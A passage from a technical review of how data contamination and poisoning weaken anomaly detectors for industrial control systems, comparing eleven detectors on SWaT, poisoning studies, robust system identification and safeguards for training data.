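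The defence helped on all four datasets, but the scores use point adjustment, which inflates them. The attacks were also larger than the changes the certificate typically covers, so the table shows how well the defence worked in these tests rather than what it guarantees.

The guarantee covers very small changes. With another detector on the water data, 99.5% of windows had a certificate, and the average DTW limit was 0.189. If the readings have a standard deviation of 1, that limit covers a constant offset of only about 0.027 on one steady signal over a 50-sample window. Liu and colleagues found weaker guarantees on some datasets with many signals, which is a concern for a plant with 50 or more. They didn't test SWaT, WADI or HAI.

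The amount of computation depends on the detector. The small autoencoder uses 2,544 multiplications per run, so a thousand runs would need about 2.5 million, which a single-board computer can easily handle. The WADI autoencoder took 1.84 milliseconds per run in simulation, so it would need 1.84 seconds to process the thousand copies one after another, which is too slow to make a decision every second.

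A robustness certificate for small changes to the readings doesn't cover the main danger in a plant, which is large false readings that agree with one another. If a tank could overflow, a separate level switch wired to its own alarm would probably be a better first investment, because it would still work if the telemetry were falsified.

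## What happens when the training data are corrupted

A detector that learns only from normal operation relies entirely on its training data to define what is normal. If those data include readings from an attack, the detector may accept similar readings later, even if nobody tampers with its inputs while it is running. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) points out that training data are rarely as clean as researchers assume, because nobody knows beforehand which samples are anomalies.

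### How bad samples get in

Training data can be contaminated without an attacker. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues describe missing labels, attack labels that don't line up with the sensor data, and careless merging of exported files. A preprocessing fault or an intruder in the historian can also distort stored values. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds logging delays, miscalibrated sensors and disagreement among the people labeling the data.

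Small timing errors in the labels can contaminate the training data. If the labels for SWaT's 36 attacks each ended two minutes early, 4,320 attack samples would be labelled normal. That is 1.6% of a training set of 277,000 normal samples, roughly the size Ozbek and colleagues used.

### Damage to the model and to the threshold

Suppose a sensor's normal readings have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. A simple detector squares each reading's distance from the training mean and divides by the training variance, so an attack that adds 10 millimetres scores about 100. If a share ε of the training samples comes from that attack, the mean moves towards it, the variance grows, and the score falls to

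(1 − ε)² · 10² / (1 + ε(1 − ε) · 10²).

The attack's score falls from 49 with 1% contamination to 9 with 9%. But normal samples also score lower, about 0.2 on average instead of 1, so engineers can still detect the attack if they reset the threshold using clean data.

Clean validation data may not be available, because validation data usually come from the same archive as the training data. Suppose 2% of the validation samples are unlabelled attacks, and the model correctly gives them the highest anomaly scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile then falls in the middle of the attack scores, and the detector misses half of all similar attacks. If 10% of the validation samples are attacks, it misses nine-tenths of them.

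### Eleven detectors on contaminated SWaT data

Ozbek and colleagues measured the damage to the model alone. They trained 11 detectors on SWaT samples labelled normal, then repeated the training with three kinds of contamination:

- **Random injection** adds randomly chosen attack samples to the normal data.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack samples closest to the average normal sample.
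- **Feature noise** adds small random errors to some of the stored normal samples.

Ozbek and colleagues added or altered samples numbering 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set and ran each test with three random seeds. They assumed that the attacker could change the training data but not the validation data, the test data or the running detector. For each trained detector, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on clean, labelled validation data. The table shows the largest loss of F1 across the 12 combinations of contamination type and amount.

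| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Largest loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 samples | 0.881 | 0.442 | 140 s |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with nearby samples | 0.876 | 0.660 | 37 s |
| Angle-based | Spread of angles to nearby samples | 0.874 | 0.674 | 250 s |
| Plain autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.867 | 0.302 | 117 s |
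| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest sample | 0.848 | 0.648 | 264 s |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 | 17 s |
| PCA | Reconstruction error | 0.813 | 0.045 | 1.5 s |
| Histograms | Rarity of each signal's value | 0.771 | 0.007 | 4.1 s |
| Clusters | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 | 6.9 s |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a sample | 0.733 | 0.000 | 4.5 s |
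| Robust covariance | Distance from a trimmed mean | 0.726 | 0.126 | 6.2 s |

The five detectors that scored highest with clean training data also had the five largest drops in score when the data were corrupted. At their worst, the local outlier factor, angle-based and nearest-neighbour detectors scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than flagging every sample.

These three detectors are fragile because they compare each sample with a few training samples near it. For the nearest-neighbour detector, five stored samples from an attack can make the rest of that attack look familiar. With 1% random injection, its training subset of 50,000 samples would contain about 500 attack samples. Roughly two-thirds of those would come from SWaT's ten-hour attack, about one for every two minutes. The detector's F1 fell from 0.848 to 0.335. Resetting the threshold can't fix this, because many attack samples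 now score as low as normal ones.

PCA and the isolation forest summarise the data more broadly. PCA keeps the directions that account for 90% of the variance, and a few added samples barely change those directions. The isolation forest counts the random splits needed to separate a sample from the rest. Each of its 100 trees uses only 256 samples. At the highest level of injection, about 23 of these would be attack samples, which is apparently too few to make attacks hard to separate.

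The autoencoders fall in between. Training minimises the average error, so a few attack samples have little effect, but a network with spare capacity can learn to rebuild them too. The plain autoencoder's score declined gradually, to 0.566 with 10% random injection. The LSTM autoencoder's score dropped to 0.440 with only 1%, its worst result. Ozbek and colleagues don't explain this. The added samples may have formed windows that jump between unrelated moments, and learning to rebuild those may have made the network too permissive.

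PCA therefore looks like a good compromise. Its F1 on clean data is 0.068 lower than the LSTM autoencoder's, but it never falls below about 0.77. The isolation forest is even more stable, but it misses 42% of attack samples before any contamination, compared with 31% for PCA and 20% for the LSTM autoencoder.

### Why noise did little, and other limits

Feature noise hardly affected any detector. The noise on each signal had a standard deviation 15% of the signal's own, which raises the total spread of an altered signal by only about 1%. The noise was also random, so it didn't create a consistent new pattern for the detectors to learn. The result doesn't cover larger errors or a lasting bias across several sensors.

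Ozbek and colleagues split the data differently for the LSTM autoencoder than for the other ten detectors, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with theirs. For the autoencoder, they kept the data in time order and labelled a 30-sample window as an attack if it contained any attack sample. For the others, they split individual samples at random, which puts near-copies of most test samples in the training data. Near-copies of normal samples probably raised the neighbour-based detectors' scores on clean data, and near-copies of attack samples probably made those scores fall further when the training data were corrupted. The reversal might be smaller with a split in time order.

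The source of the normal samples is also in some doubt. Ozbek and colleagues say they pooled SWaT's normal and attack recordings, but their pool has 449,919 samples, fewer than the 496,800 in the attack-free recording alone. Attacks make up 12.14% of the pool, the same share as in the attack recording, so most or all of the pool may come from that recording.

Ozbek and colleagues also tuned the detectors unevenly. They searched hundreds of settings for the autoencoders and chose the final ones partly for their F1 under similarity-targeted injection, which should have made the autoencoders look more robust. They left most of the simpler detectors at or near their default settings. They also did not optimise any of the contamination to defeat a particular detector. They cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors, so PCA's stability here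 may not hold against a capable attacker.

### When an autoencoder keeps retraining

An earlier result seems to contradict these losses. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied an autoencoder that regularly retrains on new plant data. They assumed that the attacker controls a sensor, knows everything about the detector, and sends the same false readings to the PLC and the detector. The autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant SWaT attacks at their original size.

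When Kravchik and Shabtai made the attacks smaller, four of the ten escaped detection. Adding two related signals to the model made three of those four detectable, and halving the alarm threshold did the same for the fourth.

The attacker's task is much harder here than in Ozbek and colleagues' study. The existing detector screens the retraining data, admitting only readings that raise no alarm. The false readings also must not cause false alarms on normal data, because those might alert the operators. Ozbek and colleagues put attack samples straight into the training set without any screening, as a faulty export would.

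Later the same year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) showed that this resistance was less general. The researchers simulated seven SWaT attacks on tank-level sensors and hid all seven from a detector that used two-sample windows. With 30-sample windows, they still hid six. Some of these detectors modelled the same four signals that had stopped poisoning in the earlier study, so adding related signals isn't a dependable defence. The attacks were simulated from normal recordings because the true sensor values during the real attacks weren't available, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

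Kravchik and colleagues also tested defences. Lower thresholds made poisoning harder, and on SWaT the threshold could drop to a quarter of its default without causing false alarms. Longer windows also helped and only slightly reduced detection performance, with average F1 falling from 0.846 for single samples to between 0.824 and 0.831 for windows of 10 to 40. On artificial data, running two detectors with different window lengths raised the number of poisoned sequences needed from at most eight for either detector alone to 62, but didn't prevent the attack.

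A 2022 extension, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, added a simulated chemical plant and found that a process under active control is harder to poison.

### Bayesian filters

Ozbek and colleagues didn't test a Bayesian filter, and the evidence from elsewhere is indirect. A filter needs a plant model, which engineers often fit to recorded data by least squares, a method sensitive to outliers. For a signal that follows xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + noise, with a noise variance of 1, least squares estimates the coefficient as about 0.51 instead of 0.9 if 1% of the readings, scattered through a long recording, are 20 units too high. The estimated noise variance rises from 1 to 6.8, which widens the 99% limit on the innovation from 2.6 to 6.7. The filter then predicts less accurately and flags only larger errors.

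Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, tested this on simulated systems with 50 variables and up to 10% corrupted samples. The error of ordinary least squares grew with the corrupted share, and longer recordings didn't reduce it. Their alternatives estimate the model and the set of bad samples together, by minimising

Σ zₜ zₜ₊₁ ‖xₜ₊₁ − A xₜ‖²,

where A is the matrix to estimate and zₜ is 1 for a sample to keep and 0 for one to drop. Each term needs two clean samples in a row, so one bad reading can spoil two terms. Most of these alternatives did much better than least squares and improved with more data. However, the method assumes that the user knows how many samples are corrupted, which a plant wouldn't.

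Other methods have guarantees under narrower conditions. In *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025), the extra error grows with the square root of the share of corrupted recordings, so quadrupling that share at most roughly doubles the extra error. The guarantee requires many separate recordings, with only a small share corrupted. *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers systems whose state the sensors don't fully reveal, the usual setting for a Kalman filter. Its guarantee holds even if attacks occur at nearly half of all time steps, but only if they enter through channels fixed in advance.

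Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, shows that corrupted records can bias a fitted model and still pass standard residual tests. Russo recommends also checking the records against prior knowledge of the system and its noise. Sensor specifications are one source of such knowledge.

NSIBF learns its plant model with neural networks and then applies Bayesian filtering, so it could have the weaknesses of both approaches, but nobody appears to have tested it with contaminated training data.

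### Reinforcement learning

RL agents that raise alarms learn from labels, so mislabelled attacks change their rewards. With RLAD's rewards, an alarm pays when the probability of an anomaly, p, is above one in six. If a share m of anomalies carries the label "normal", the agent learns to raise an alarm only when

p > 1 / (6(1 − m)).

If half the anomalies in the training data are mislabelled as normal, the agent raises an alarm only when the probability of an anomaly reaches one in three. If more than five-sixths are mislabelled, it never raises an alarm.

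Errors from false rewards can also spread, because Q-learning builds each state's value from the values of later states. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) warns that these errors can compound over time. Its more robust algorithm limits them but leaves a small error that grows with the probability of corruption. When only the rewards are corrupted, no algorithm can avoid an error of that order. Compounding could matter a great deal for an agent that restarts equipment, but it matters less for one that only raises alarms, because errors in future value cancel when that agent compares its two actions.

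The closest experiment comes from *Toward Deep Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2020), which trained a deep Q-network with 60 labelled anomalies and a large unlabelled set. As the share of hidden anomalies in the unlabelled set rose from 2% to 12%, performance stayed stable on five of 13 datasets and clearly declined on the rest. The data covered network traffic, thyroid disease, human movement and forest cover, so the result is weak evidence about industrial plants.

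### Keeping the training data clean

The most direct safeguard is a record of where each stretch of training data came from, who exported it and what they changed. A checksum made when the historian stores a file can reveal later edits, but not values that were wrong when they arrived. Engineers can catch some of these by comparing the data with maintenance logs, operator notes and readings from independent instruments.

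Automatic cleaning can help remove the contamination that remains. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) track how closely an autoencoder's output resembles each sample early in training, then remove samples whose pattern is unusual. The method doesn't need to know how much of the data is contaminated. In a plant, though, unusual samples may come from legitimate operations, such as a start-up or the first run of a backup pump, while a ten-hour attack supplies thousands of similar samples that may not look unusual. An engineer should therefore review the flagged samples before they are deleted.

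*IMPACT* (2026) relabels suspect samples as anomalies and learns from them. On some datasets, its performance improved as contamination rose from 2% to 10%. But the contaminating samples came from the test anomalies, so finding them gave the detector unusually relevant examples.

If checking the whole archive is impractical, engineers should at least check the data used to set the threshold. A few carefully verified days covering the plant's main operating states would prevent the threshold error described earlier, but they can't fix a model that has learned to reconstruct attacks.

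Engineers should test each retrained model on anomalies as well as normal data, because successful poisoning leaves performance on normal data intact. They can keep a fixed set of recorded faults, plus normal recordings with artificial offsets added, and run each new version on it before release. If the new version misses an anomaly that the previous one caught, they should delay the update until they know why. They should also compare it with the original version, since small losses could each look harmless but add up over several updates.
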